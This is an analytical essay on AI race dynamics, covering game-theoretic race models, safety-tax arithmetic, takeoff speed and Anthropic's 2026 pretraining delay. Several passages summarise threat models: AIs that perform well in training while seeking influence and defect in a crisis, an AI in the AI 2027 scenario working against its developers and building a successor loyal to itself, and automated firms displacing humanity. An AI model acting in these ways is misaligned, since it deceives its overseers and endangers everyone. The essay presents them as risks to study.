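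Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed catastrophe to be worse than losing. Two states each choose whether to pause, which makes their AI safe, or to race, which leaves a 15% chance that the winner loses control of it. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas then give:

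| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if not |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In the middle case, which economists call a *coordination game* or *stag hunt*, both states would rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone. In the top row, each state races even if it knows the other will pause.

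An unequal race can have a different result. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both paused, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this world *subversion*.

All of these models end when somebody wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep earning money until a disaster ends both businesses. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Either firm can slow down or speed up at any time. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and each firm can count on the other to hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself.

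In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can tolerate a good deal of danger before they prefer restraint. Suppose racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, safety research moves at half the speed of racing, and the risk is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research only if the risk is above 5% a year. This threshold counts only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to others would restrain themselves more readily.

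Restraint also becomes harder if the firms can hide their best systems. A firm that breaks an understanding to hold back can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. *Racing to the Precipice* found that information about capabilities made races more dangerous, but the teams in its model choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other afterwards. When firms can respond, each can use that information to punish the other for speeding up.

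### Legg's objection and the replies to it

People in the field were arguing about what counts as winning before these models existed. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described realising in 2002 that his early AI designs, if they had worked at all, would have killed people. He wrote that AI researchers vividly feared that somebody else would solve the problem first, but did not feel the same fear that they might kill six billion people by mistake.

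Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought that anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, and it was trying to solve a harder problem with fewer of the available methods.

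Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that arriving sooner was pointless unless you knew that your plan led somewhere good, and that a project that omitted Friendliness to save time was only working toward destruction. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was "pass-fail" and that researchers were not "being graded on a curve", so having a rival close behind would not lower the standard they had to meet.

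Legg was not persuaded. He said most AI researchers he talked to thought the whole idea of AI safety was nuts. If one of them was going to start a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, because a perfect design would be no use if an earlier machine had already killed everyone.

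Either side could be right, depending on how safe a hurried team can make its AI. Suppose a careless rival's AI has a 1% chance of being safe. If a team is thorough, its AI has a 90% chance of being safe but only a 5% chance of being first. If the team hurries, its AI has a 20% chance of being safe and a 50% chance of being first. The chance that the first AI is safe is then about 5% if the team is thorough and more than 10% if it hurries. But if the hurried AI is no safer than the rival's, hurrying leaves only a 1% chance.

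Nesov thought the second case applied. He agreed that if doom was otherwise almost certain, people should use a plan they knew had a 1% chance of success. But he thought hurried precautions would have less than a 1% chance. Somebody who has found 100 bits of a 150-bit key gains nothing by finding ten more, because the lock opens only with all 150.

This would change the outcome of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each extra precaution adds some safety. If safety is all or nothing, like Nesov's key, the follower can overtake a fully safe leader only by building an AI that is certain to cause a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to the follower and losing is worth 1 − *e*, so at any enmity below 1 the follower prefers to lose, and the leader can take as long as it needs. The race would therefore end among people who knew that safety worked this way, but anyone who thought partial precautions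 were enough would still be a danger.

Yudkowsky hoped that few such people could build an AI. He thought there was a limit to how clever someone could be and still rush to build one, and that people near the limit would soon change their minds, as he had. A commenter answered that clever people could have different values and might be willing to take more risks with other people's lives, or could work for an institution that pushed them to take those risks. Legg is evidence against Yudkowsky's hope, since he took the danger seriously and later co-founded one of the leading developers.

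### Trojan horses

Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) distinguishes people who are racing from a situation that rewards racing. For example, champions might play chess as hard as they can at a tournament where all the prizes are for draughts. They would be playing chess, but it would be a poor strategy.

Grace's main image is of several cities, each determined to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are pulling in their horses doesn't show that it is wise to pull in yours. Grace thought the distinction mattered because people use the supposed race to excuse imposing enormous risks on others and giving up on persuading competitors to slow down.

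The Trojan horse comparison is less apt in one respect. A city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it, but a developer that holds back can still be killed by a rival's AI. Grace's argument shows that an unsafe AI is not a prize, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do if its rivals are going to build one anyway.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the most extreme answer to whether an unsafe AI counts as a win in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. If so, a project that finishes gets the same payoff as one that loses. Even a purely selfish developer who believed this would have no reason to race and a strong reason to stop everyone else.

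We can use the follower's choice in the model of Armstrong and colleagues to test less extreme views. Let *r* be the chance that a project's hurried AI is safe, and *q* the chance that its rival's AI is safe. Hurrying is worth *r*, and letting the rival win is worth (1 − *e*)*q*, where *e* is enmity. If *r* is 1% and *q* is 50%, hurrying makes sense only if *e* is above 0.98. In this case, the replies to Legg succeed unless one thinks defeat is almost as bad as extinction.

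If *r* is 60% and *q* is 80%, hurrying makes sense at any enmity above 0.25, which would include most military rivals. If the rival is itself careless, with *q* at 2%, hurrying makes sense at any enmity as long as *r* is above 2%, which was Legg's argument.

### When a race remains

Few AI company leaders think that building superintelligence would mean almost certain death. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, mentions that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Even these estimates leave a large chance that the winner would get what it wanted.

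The post considers two sides that can each build superintelligence or refrain. If neither builds, nothing changes. If only one builds, it wins a prize worth *W*, unless it loses control of its AI, which costs both sides *D*. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint if the chance of losing control is greater than

*W* / (*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a side would refrain only if the risk were above 50%, even if it trusted its rival to refrain. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, and an agreement to refrain can hold if each side can verify that the other is keeping it. The formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because a side that trusts its rival to refrain doesn't expect to lose.

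Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, greater danger does nothing to stop the race. If superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone whoever builds it, a state faces that 30% whether it builds first or waits. The risk cancels out, and only the difference between winning and losing affects the state's choice. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't change the point at which states deploy their AIs, even though it makes deployment a much worse idea. Tan calls the range in which they deploy at an expected loss the *suicide region*. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize with the losers.

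The cancellation explains why models of the same race can disagree. According to Tan, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* found that states could cooperate stably if the harm from a misaligned AI outweighed the advantage of being first. In that model both sides choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and each assumes the other will continue.

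The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whether one side builds or two, which is unlikely if racing makes people careless. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, and a lone builder would take enough time to keep the risk of catastrophe at 20%. If a second state joins in, both hurry, and the risk doubles to 40%. Joining gives the second state an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, but it is worth −3.6, compared with −2.6 for staying out. The second state therefore does better by letting its rival finish alone, even though that means losing.

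*The Manhattan Trap* gives reasons to expect this kind of increase. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would overwhelm every other military, even those with advanced AIs. An AI could do that only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. An AI that powerful would also be the worst kind to lose control of. The assumption that makes winning so valuable therefore makes an unsafe victory more likely and more harmful. Even a safe victory might not benefit the winning country's citizens, since the few people who controlled the AI could use it to stage a coup.

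The paper's example shows how a race can continue despite this argument. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese domination as equal to extinction, so it builds. If inspections could lower the chance of China building it to below 10%, the United States would hold back, even with the same fears.

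A state might not need much reassurance about its rival to choose restraint. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. A state that placed a higher value on being the sole winner would need better odds.

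Both sides also have to judge the risk correctly. As more governments become able to build superintelligence, it becomes more likely that at least one will badly underestimate the danger and go ahead. Shulman and Armstrong worried about the most optimistic competitors for this reason. A government that understands the danger, and knows that an unsafe AI would not be a victory, may still hurry because it expects a careless rival to build superintelligence first.

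Governments can misjudge their rivals' progress too. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. When it discovered the error in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Inspections might have prevented that mistake, because the real gap was large. Based on the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, inspections showing that the two countries were almost level could have made a decisive race more dangerous, unless each side could also see the other slow down and respond in kind.

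## What safety costs when progress is gradual or shared

Most race models end when somebody wins. If AI improves gradually, or if several developers stay close together, there may never be a winner. A careful developer that falls behind still has its customers, computers and researchers, so it loses only some of its influence over the future. The size of that loss depends mainly on whether safety work delays the developer once or slows it down for as long as it operates.

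### Two developers that double every year

Suppose two developers start out equal, and the amount of work each one's AI can do doubles every year. One of them stops for three months to test its AI, then resumes at the same growth rate. It stays three months behind, so its AI can always do about 84% (2^(−1/4)) as much work as its rival's, and it keeps about 46% of the two developers' total capability.

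Now suppose the careful developer never stops, but people have to check some of what its AI does, so its capability grows by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2. Each doubling takes about 13 months instead of 12. The difference is hard to notice in the first year but compounds each year.

| Years later | Share after a single three-month delay | Share when growing by a factor of 1.9 a year |
|---|---|---|
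| 1 | 46% | 49% |
| 3 | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | 46% | 37% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% |
| 50 | 46% | 7% |

The running penalty causes the smaller loss of the two for a little over three years. After that it causes the larger loss, which is still growing after fifty years.

The careful developer's share stays at 46% only if a developer's size doesn't affect its growth. A larger developer may earn more, buy more computers and grow faster, in which case a single delay compounds too. If growth speeds up with size as in the equation Davidson used for whole economies, the careful developer's share would fall from 46% to about 26% by the time its rival had grown tenfold. But if the careful developer can learn from what its rival publishes or releases, it will make up some of the three months and end up with more than 46%.

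A running penalty doesn't always slow growth, either. If a safe AI does 5% less work for customers but its developer spends as much on research as before, the developer would keep about 49% of the total indefinitely. The penalty compounds only when the lost work would have gone into improving the AI or paying for more computers. That is likely true of much of the work at an AI company that uses its own models for research.

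### Four cases

The same two penalties affect a fast takeoff very differently from a gradual one. Suppose that in a fast takeoff an AI needs one week after crossing the threshold to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that in a gradual one each developer doubles its capability every year and none can dominate. The careful developer is either level with a careless rival or a year ahead. With a 5% running penalty, the careful developer's AI improves itself at 95% of the normal speed in the fast cases, and its capability grows by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 2 in the gradual ones.

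| Takeoff and lead | Effect of a three-month delay | Effect of a 5% running penalty | Which cost decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, a year ahead | Still wins alone, nine months early | Takeoff lasts nine hours longer | One-time delay, if it uses up almost the whole year |
| Fast, level | Rival wins alone | Finishes nine hours after its rival | One-time delay |
| Gradual, a year ahead | Share falls from 67% to 63% | Share falls to 55% after ten years and below half after 14 | Running penalty, slowly |
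| Gradual, level | Share falls from 50% to 46% | Share falls to 37% after ten years | Running penalty |

Early writers on AI risk had in mind the second row, or a worse version of it in which the careful project also started behind. In that case, nine hours could still be decisive if the winner could switch off its rival's computers as soon as it finished, but three months of testing would put a careful project at much greater risk.

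A developer that is a year ahead in a gradual takeoff can accept both disadvantages and still stay ahead for some time. With the 5% penalty, its rival needs more than 13 years to catch up. The lead still runs out eventually, but the developer can use that time to make its safe AI cheaper to run or to persuade governments to impose the same precautions on everyone.

A fast takeoff can also end with several close rivals instead of one winner, and running penalties matter from then on.

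A share of capability is only a rough guide to safety. A 37% share is enough if one Friendly AI can hold off several unfriendly ones, but even 46% is too little if protecting people requires most AIs to be safe, as in one of the cases Yudkowsky described in 2006.

### Whether a safe AI has to be competitive

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff with many developers, and he chose his research accordingly. In 2017 he wrote that a method for aligning AI should be *competitive*, meaning that developers who used it could build systems about as efficient and capable as the best anyone could build by any method. Without that condition the problem is trivial, because a developer could avoid building an unsafe AI by building something far less capable, such as a spreadsheet.

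He allowed for safety to take extra resources, and would count a method as a success if this overhead was *sublinear*, meaning that the fraction of resources going into safety research and into running AI safely shrank towards zero as AI became more powerful. This might suffice because an ongoing penalty that shrinks quickly enough does no more harm than a short delay. In the example of the two developers, suppose the careful developer's growth factor is 5% below its rival's in the first year, 2.5% below in the second, 1.25% below in the third, and so on. Its share then levels off at about 47%.

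Christiano gave two reasons for setting the standard so high. The first was that people are bad at judging a handicap in advance. If a safe AI has to do without some useful technique, it will clearly be at a disadvantage, but it is very hard to tell whether the disadvantage is 2% or 90%, and easy to assume that it will probably be manageable. The second was that developers would have to agree to use an uncompetitive method, because otherwise the most efficient systems would belong to whoever accepted the greatest risk of catastrophe. He thought society would be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but that a larger loss would make agreement harder, especially between countries.

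He later gave an example of a sensible precaution that could greatly limit what people gain from AI. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and explains it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse such proposals, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. That range presumably grows as AIs improve, because people won't be able to follow as many of their best ideas. This would increase the penalty for safety, which Christiano needed to shrink.

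Researchers at MIRI thought a much less efficient AI would be good enough, because they were thinking about a project far ahead of everyone else. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future in a fundraising post. People would need a stable period to think before deciding what to do with the future, and before that, somebody would have to end the period in which a careless project might cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was with a "minimal aligned AGI", an artificial general intelligence with only the abilities needed for that job, since each further ability would make it harder to align. The project that built it would need a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions.

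*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrects two misreadings. Some readers thought MIRI was describing its own plan, but it was describing the course of events that would surprise it least if things turned out well. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do only the minimum safety work. MIRI wanted them to do as much safety work as possible on a system with as few abilities as possible.

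Former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor recalled that her colleagues expected this AI to be so far ahead of its competition that it could be much less efficient than an unrestricted one. Being slower matters much more without such a lead. Suppose a safe AI improves at a tenth of the normal speed. If it has a year's lead and takeoff normally takes a week, it needs ten weeks and still finishes almost ten months before its rival starts. If it starts level with a rival that doubles every year, then after ten years it has doubled once and the rival ten times, leaving it with 0.2% of their combined total.

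MIRI itself worried about a one-time delay. It did not expect that most approaches to AI could be aligned after they were developed without delays of several years, so it wanted researchers to settle early on an approach that would be easier to understand and align.

Wei Dai thought both sides were too optimistic. He argued that a safe AI needs something complicated at its core, such as a human controller or a process for working out what people value, and that its developers have to design, maintain and defend every extra part. Christiano agreed that this would add costs, but extra running costs of 0.1% and 1,000% both seemed quite plausible to him, and nobody in the discussion had evidence that could narrow the range.

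### How the safety tax might rise and fall

In the examples so far, safety takes about the same effort at every level of capability. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested drawing a curve that shows how much safety developers need at each level of capability to avoid a disaster. He measured both by the total work put into them, so the safety tax is the ratio of safety work to capability work. If developers have put 1,000 researcher-months into capability and need 100 for safety, the tax is 10%.

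When researchers find a lasting solution to a safety problem, the work needed for safety stops growing and the safety tax falls as capability rises. When a problem keeps coming back, the tax may stay the same or rise. Cotton-Barratt expected most dangerous technologies to involve both kinds of problem, with a tax that rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level. Whether people are willing to bear the tax depends on how high the peak is, how long it lasts and how high the tax stays afterwards.

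A high peak in the penalty can do lasting damage even if it is temporary. Suppose the careful one of our two developers grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year for four years, then finds a solution that removes the penalty. By then it is about 20 months behind, and its share of the total stays at 24% from then on. A permanent penalty of 1% a year would take more than a century to do as much harm. In a fast takeoff the peak would pass much sooner, because a project that normally doubled every week would get through the same range of capability in four weeks, even with the same penalty.

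There is one of these curves for each level of risk that people are willing to accept. If they understand a danger well, the curves lie close together, and a little more work makes things much safer. With AI the curves may be far apart. A tax of 10% might reduce the risk of disaster to 1% or leave it at 50%, and developers might not find out which until it was too late.

AI also differs from other dangerous technologies in that it can do the research itself. Better AI will speed up work on both the capability and the safety of the next AI, probably by different amounts. Suppose safety requires a tenth as much work as capability. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive, developers have to spend 50 cents on safety for every dollar on capability. If the two productivity gains are swapped, they have to spend only two cents.

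Cotton-Barratt guessed that the tax would peak when AI was mildly to moderately superintelligent. AIs about as clever as people would find it hard to build up power of their own or run a secret laboratory, and a company watching for an AI trying to steer its research would have a good chance of catching it. By the time AIs were vastly superintelligent, people and earlier AIs would probably have worked out much of the theory and had a lot of practice. In between, AI might have automated some kinds of research but not others. He thought capability research would probably be automated first, because it is easier to measure gains in capability than gains in safety.

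He was not very confident in this picture. The fall after the peak seems the most doubtful part, since it requires either that methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next or that people can trust the AIs that find new methods. If neither is true, the tax keeps rising and a careful developer keeps losing ground. If he is right, it makes sense to agree well before the peak on how to share the burden, and AI might help with the negotiations.

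### Paying only for the dangerous tasks

A 2026 proposal would make a very high safety tax affordable by applying it to very few tasks. Most AI tasks couldn't cause a catastrophe however badly they went, so developers could use an ordinary model for those and keep a slow, expensive and heavily vetted one for the fraction of a percent that could. They might also run extra checks on each step the expensive model took. If 0.1% of tasks are dangerous and each costs 100 times as much as an ordinary task, the developer's total costs rise by about 10%.

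Some of these tasks are easy to identify, such as training and releasing a new frontier model. Developers could also arrange their work so that the dangerous steps happen in only a few places, much as a company gives only a few employees direct access to its bank account. Governments might go further and require the use of approved AIs for certain decisions in AI development.

The saving depends heavily on what fraction of tasks is dangerous. If it is 1% instead of 0.1%, using a hundred times the resources on those tasks almost doubles the total.

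Finding the dangerous tasks is also harder than the arithmetic implies. Suppose 1,000 of a million tasks are dangerous, and a filter recognises 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 11,000 tasks, more than 90% of them harmless. The overall cost rises by 109%, compared with 10% for a perfect filter, and the filter still misses ten dangerous tasks. To keep the extra cost below 20%, it would have to flag no more than about one harmless task in a thousand.

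Safety measures can add little to a company's average costs but a lot to the cost of its AI research. Frontier AI development is among the tasks that most need protection, and it also determines how fast a developer improves. If 5% of the steps in that research needed protection that made them a hundred times as expensive, the research would cost about six times as much. The company's total costs might barely rise, because research could be a small part of what its AI does, but the company would quickly fall behind.

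Despite these problems, the proposal would probably work well for tasks such as running a power grid, where the dangerous steps are easy to recognise and nobody is racing to carry them out. But it does not protect against harm that builds up from millions of ordinary tasks, none of which looks dangerous by itself.

### Why gradual progress might be safer

In a fast takeoff, the danger from AI never looks much more obvious than it does today. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out in 2022 that people who already worry about extinction would therefore have to do most of the work to prevent it. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same faults first, and companies assign large teams to work on them because they want to sell products that do what customers ask. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would obviously try simple versions of several methods safety researchers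 had proposed, such as using existing AIs to help people judge the answers of new ones. He thought safety researchers should try to anticipate the faults that companies would miss.

If Shlegeris is right, gradual progress also forces careless developers to do some safety work, because a developer whose AI ignores its instructions loses customers. A careful developer falls behind only by taking precautions that customers don't notice or value.

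One commenter argued that those precautions are the ones that matter, because companies will adjust their systems only until customers stop seeing problems, which leaves hidden problems unfixed. Shlegeris replied that people do notice when a system is slightly off, as many had with Facebook's news feed, which seemed to give too much weight to clicks. The commenter answered that Facebook had changed its feed because people complained, and that nobody would complain about a fault they hadn't noticed.

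Another commenter doubted that industrial fixes would carry over to superintelligence. Engineers might make a self-driving car behave well most of the time by adding a thousand small corrections, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, but they would learn very little about controlling a superintelligence. A third pointed out that some work takes years however many people do it, because arguments take time to mature and textbooks take time to write. Even a gradual takeoff could therefore be too fast, for example if it lasted ten years and the safety work took eleven.

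*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs OpenAI's reasons for preferring gradual progress, although its two authors did not work there and did not fully accept the argument. Developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, which works better if the next is only slightly more capable. Legislators tend to respond to past events, so they can do more once powerful AI exists than before. Gradual progress also lets people get used to one change before the next arrives.

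The same argument suggests that delay could make takeoff more dangerous, because unused computing power would pile up during a pause and progress might then be faster and more sudden. A company might therefore make takeoff safer by moving sooner. One commenter guessed that a pause would gain about six months now and lose about three months later, when AI was more powerful. On those figures, the pause is worthwhile unless a month of work during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month today. Another commenter objected that a company can choose to go faster now but can only hope that a slow takeoff follows, since the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology.

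Gradual progress also means more developers will have powerful AI. The post suggested that this would matter less if takeoff came soon, while the leading laboratories were few, Western and unusually worried about safety. That hope now looks weak because Chinese developers are only months behind.

### Why it might not be

A sudden danger gives people an obvious moment to stop and check. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worked out whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and others later studied whether particle collisions at CERN could destroy the Earth. There is no such moment in a series of small upgrades to AI, because each upgrade resembles the last, which did no harm, and developers have less and less reason to delay it. But if each of 100 upgrades has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

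Familiarity may also make people less careful. Few people check a calculator's answers by hand. If AIs are right nearly all the time for ten years, people may stop checking their answers too, and miss the rare ones that are wrong or dishonest.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how people might lose control during a gradual takeoff without anyone seizing it. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure. For instance, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and AI would widen this gap by making people far better at the measurable task. At first, people would notice when a measure was misleading and choose a better one. Eventually, correcting the measures would become too complicated for them, and they would leave it to AIs that were pursuing measurable goals of their own. The police might then hide their failures and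 companies might manipulate their customers while all the official figures improved.

People would get richer for a while, so they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. Some countries might slow down sharply, but Christiano expected them to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily.

He also described a more violent ending. An AI that seeks influence has good reason to perform well in training and make itself useful, so developers may unknowingly select for such AIs. These AIs would keep behaving well until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once. The AIs would then gain more by ceasing to cooperate.

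Smaller failures might give some warning of this. But Christiano thought people might not manage an expensive response until they had seen a clear warning, and that if they were good at catching small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one. Competent safety work would then prevent the failures that people needed to see to justify doing more of it. He thought gradual progress was dangerous, but that fast progress would make all these problems worse.

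Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, because waiting for people slows them down, and they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. These companies sell people excellent products at very low prices, so it is almost impossible to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

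Critch told the story in several versions to show that the details hardly matter. Software might replace the engineers before the managers, or banks might automate themselves instead of being left out. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Similarly, aligning or closing a single company would not change where the economy was heading, so Critch thought people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

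Christiano objected that a company with an aligned AI could automate as fully, trade in the same web and produce as efficiently as any other. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. This objection is strong if safe AI is competitive, because careful companies would then keep their share of the economy and their owners would still be in charge of them. If safe AI stays less competitive, careful companies slowly shrink, and something like Critch's story can happen even if none of them lowers its standards. Even competitive safe AI wouldn't prevent all the harm in that story, because a company can serve its shareholders well while its pollution harms everyone else, and people have usually needed laws to stop that.

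In one of Critch's versions, governments do pass laws, but some countries keep theirs loose to attract business, and the stricter ones have to loosen theirs or fall behind. How soon that happens depends on how much the laws slow growth. Suppose developers with 95% of the world's AI capability accept rules that cut their growth from a factor of 2 a year to 1.9, while developers with the other 5% refuse. Those that accept the rules keep pace with one another, and those that refuse need about 57 years to catch up with them. If the rules cut growth to a factor of 1.5, catching up takes about ten years.

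## How much delay a leading developer can afford

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can give up some of its lead to spend more time on safety. Several writers have based plans for the arrival of very powerful AI on this idea, and in 2026 two of the leading companies tried it on a small scale.

### Plans for spending a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be one or two years ahead of China rather than one or two months, largely for safety. The longer lead would let the leading project stop in the middle of an intelligence explosion and spend an extra six months on alignment research. He expected AIs to do most of that research. If they worked ten times as fast as people, and sped up safety research as much as everything else, they could do five years' worth of ordinary work in those six months.

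*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, allows much less time. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them. The scenario has two endings. In one, a committee of officials and executives votes to continue development with quick fixes, because a two-month lead seems too short to allow a pause. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and a few years later the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off the suspect AI, brings in outside researchers and builds weaker systems whose reasoning people can read. The government makes other American companies hand over most of their computers, which helps OpenBrain recover the lost time. People survive, though a very small group ends up with enormous power.

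The two endings diverge at a single vote on whether OpenBrain should use its two-month lead for safety work. In the good ending, two months is enough partly because the story has the researchers succeed, and partly because the government extends the lead while OpenBrain is using it up.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by how much political will there is. An abstract of Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives these figures:

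| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Large investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handover to AIs |
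| D | A small team inside a company | Hardly any lead | Whatever the team can do with limited computing power |

The gap between leading American companies is often shorter than the low end of Greenblatt's range for Plan C, and Chinese developers have on average been seven months behind. A company in 2026 could therefore count on the upper part of that range only if its American rivals waited too.

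### Anthropic's six weeks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph of the announcement. Anthropic had decided that these models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Much of the extra time was for protecting the model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had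 prompted the decision.

Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety projects. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report, adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and would wait longer if it had not met its standards by January.

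Under the other measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, so that AIs could not design their successors in a loop too fast for people to follow.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He said Anthropic's strategy was to set an example that rivals would have to follow to attract staff and customers, not to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. This strategy differs greatly from the Singularity Institute's plan, though Amodei conceded that the example works better when Anthropic is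 ahead, and that being ahead speeds up every developer.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, explained why a company with these beliefs would slow down without stopping. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when your company builds it quickly, and 60% when a rival builds it, dropping out would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. A shorter delay could still be worthwhile. Suppose the company is sure to finish first without the delay. If the delay raises its own chance of success from 80% to 81%, it is worthwhile only if it adds less than about five percentage points to the chance of losing the race. If the delay raises that figure to 90%, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing is less than one in three.

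Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months.

Others thought the delay was almost nothing. In an earlier post, the mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85 km/h. He supposed that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude to reach a crucial level of capability. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 12 weeks.

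Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. A third replied that if the company were faking the delay after so public a statement, somebody inside would probably say so.

### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project used its takeoff model to estimate how much each of Anthropic's measures delayed later systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the delay in pretraining postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, with a wide range of possible results. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

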